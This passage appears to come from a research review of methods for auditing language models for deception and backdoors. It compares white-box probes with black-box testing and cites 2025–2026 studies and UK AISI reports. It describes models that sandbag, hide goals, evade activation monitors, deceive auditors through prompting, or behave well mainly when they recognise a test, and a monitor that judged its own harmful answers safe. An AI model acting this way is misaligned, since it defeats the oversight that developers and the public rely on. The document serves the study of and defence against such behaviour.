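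Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has a more encouraging result for one common type of backdoor. It covers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker needs a rule $V$ that says which inputs are triggers, and needs training to teach the model that rule. The training procedure is therefore itself a way to learn $V$ from examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can run it again and get a copy $h$ of the rule, with

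$$\Pr\bigl(h(x) \neq V(x)\bigr) \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr\bigl(V(x)=1\bigr) + \varepsilon_0 \Pr\bigl(V(x)=0\bigr)$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the rate at which the backdoor fails on triggers and $\varepsilon_0$ is the rate at which it fires on other inputs. If it fails on 5% of triggers, fires on 1% of other inputs, and half the examples are triggers, the copy is wrong at most 3% of the time. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

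Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with the theorem. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together with the number of examples when the backdoor's rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard. However, the defender needs labeled examples of triggers, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model lacks. The theorem also applies only to reconstructing the rule of a known backdoor, and it excludes backdoors written directly into the weights.

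Experiments show that language models can hide behavior without cryptography. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found that prompted deception could cause both black-box and white-box audit tools to give confident wrong answers. They also cite several studies in which models evaded activation monitors. They tested two models from Cywiński and colleagues and scored each question separately. They expect an audit that combines many questions and methods to be harder to mislead.

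### The case for each approach

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue against relying on black-box audits because an auditor with the weights can run every test that an outsider can, and can also use gradients to search for failures or fine-tune the model to bring out suppressed abilities. The sandbagging game supports this, since training on one correct example recovered more ability than any prompt did. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data. This is a strong argument for access, but it doesn't depend on how good interpretability tools are, so it doesn't establish how far anyone should trust a probe or an autoencoder.

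In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI argues that a monitor that reads text has to be both trustworthy and capable enough to understand the model it watches. FAR.AI trained a monitor that judged nearly all responses accurately but declared its own answers about biological weapons safe, although the transcripts didn't identify which model had written them. A linear probe has no goals and can't collude in this way. FAR.AI also argues that a model that deceives strategically has to keep track of the truth to keep its story consistent, so its activations should contain evidence that is missing from its words.

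FAR.AI acknowledges that this argument is weaker for a model that has merely learned to answer "no" by reflex. It also acknowledges that probes can pick up the wrong pattern and may handle unfamiliar cases less well than a language-model monitor with broad knowledge. Its two examples of black-box failure are not clear-cut, because the losing team in Anthropic's audit lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the UK blue team had probes, which missed one of the two sandbagging models.

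FAR.AI expects ordinary reinforcement learning to put less pressure on activations than on outputs, so probes would stay informative for longer. If so, monitors that models evaded in targeted experiments could still be useful against a model not trained to evade them. This advantage could disappear if developers trained against the probes.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current tools leave much of a network's computation unexplained, so failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. He doesn't expect outside methods to be highly reliable either, and recommends interpretability as one layer of defense among several.

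The value of layers depends on whether they fail together. Three independent detectors that each catch 70% of deceptive models would together miss

$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%$$

If all three detectors fail on the same models, together they miss 30%, the same as one alone. Combining detectors also adds false alarms. Three independent detectors that each flag 5% of honest models would together flag about 14% of them.

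Defenders of behavioral testing can point out that a model does harm through its actions, which an examiner can check without a theory of its activations. UK AISI's *Why we're working on white box control* argues for white box methods, but it also lists several measures that could help without any understanding of a model's internals. For example, weaker models can monitor stronger ones, and developers can check AI-written code for backdoors. The strongest tools in AuditBench's main comparison also relied on prompts.

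In the Institute's experiments, methods that read the model's internals had an advantage only in the easiest setting. When researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to sandbag on simple tasks, deception probes detected it extremely well, while a monitor that read the outputs struggled. Both were less accurate with a 70-billion-parameter model and with harder tasks. On a multi-stage coding task, the probe had trouble telling sandbagging from honest mistakes, which are more common when the work is difficult.

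### Oversight in 2026

UK AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces the report, concludes that existing techniques largely work well on today's models but identifies more than twenty ways they could stop working. A model's written reasoning is currently the most informative thing to monitor, but future models may reason without writing it down. The report calls white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for such losses. Developers are starting to use linear probes in some products, but the more advanced tools remain experimental.

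Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, writes in a personal note that auditors can usually find a hidden goal the model can describe, whether they examine the model's internals or write the beginning of its reply. He says they have much more trouble with isolated backdoors, misbehavior that appears only under particular conditions, and the hardest sandbagging models, where the model may be unaware of the flaw. This distinction fits many of the audits. Taylor recommends studying which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

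UK AISI notes that leading models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. It warns in its report that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

Suppose a model raises the possibility of a test in 95% of an auditor's conversations with it. In 1,000 conversations, there would be only about 50 in which it didn't mention a test. Even if it behaved well in all 50, its true rate of misbehavior when it doesn't mention a test could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, which would make the useful sample even smaller.

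Researchers can use mechanistic methods to test how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2025 system card, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations linked to recognizing a test, suppressed them by steering, and ran the tests again. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good behavior had partly depended on recognizing the test. An examiner without access to the model's internals can make a test more realistic, but can't directly remove any remaining suspicion.

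Steering can also disrupt other parts of a model's processing, so an increase in misbehavior is informative only if steering in unrelated directions increases it less. If misbehavior didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have suppressed only some of the representations involved.
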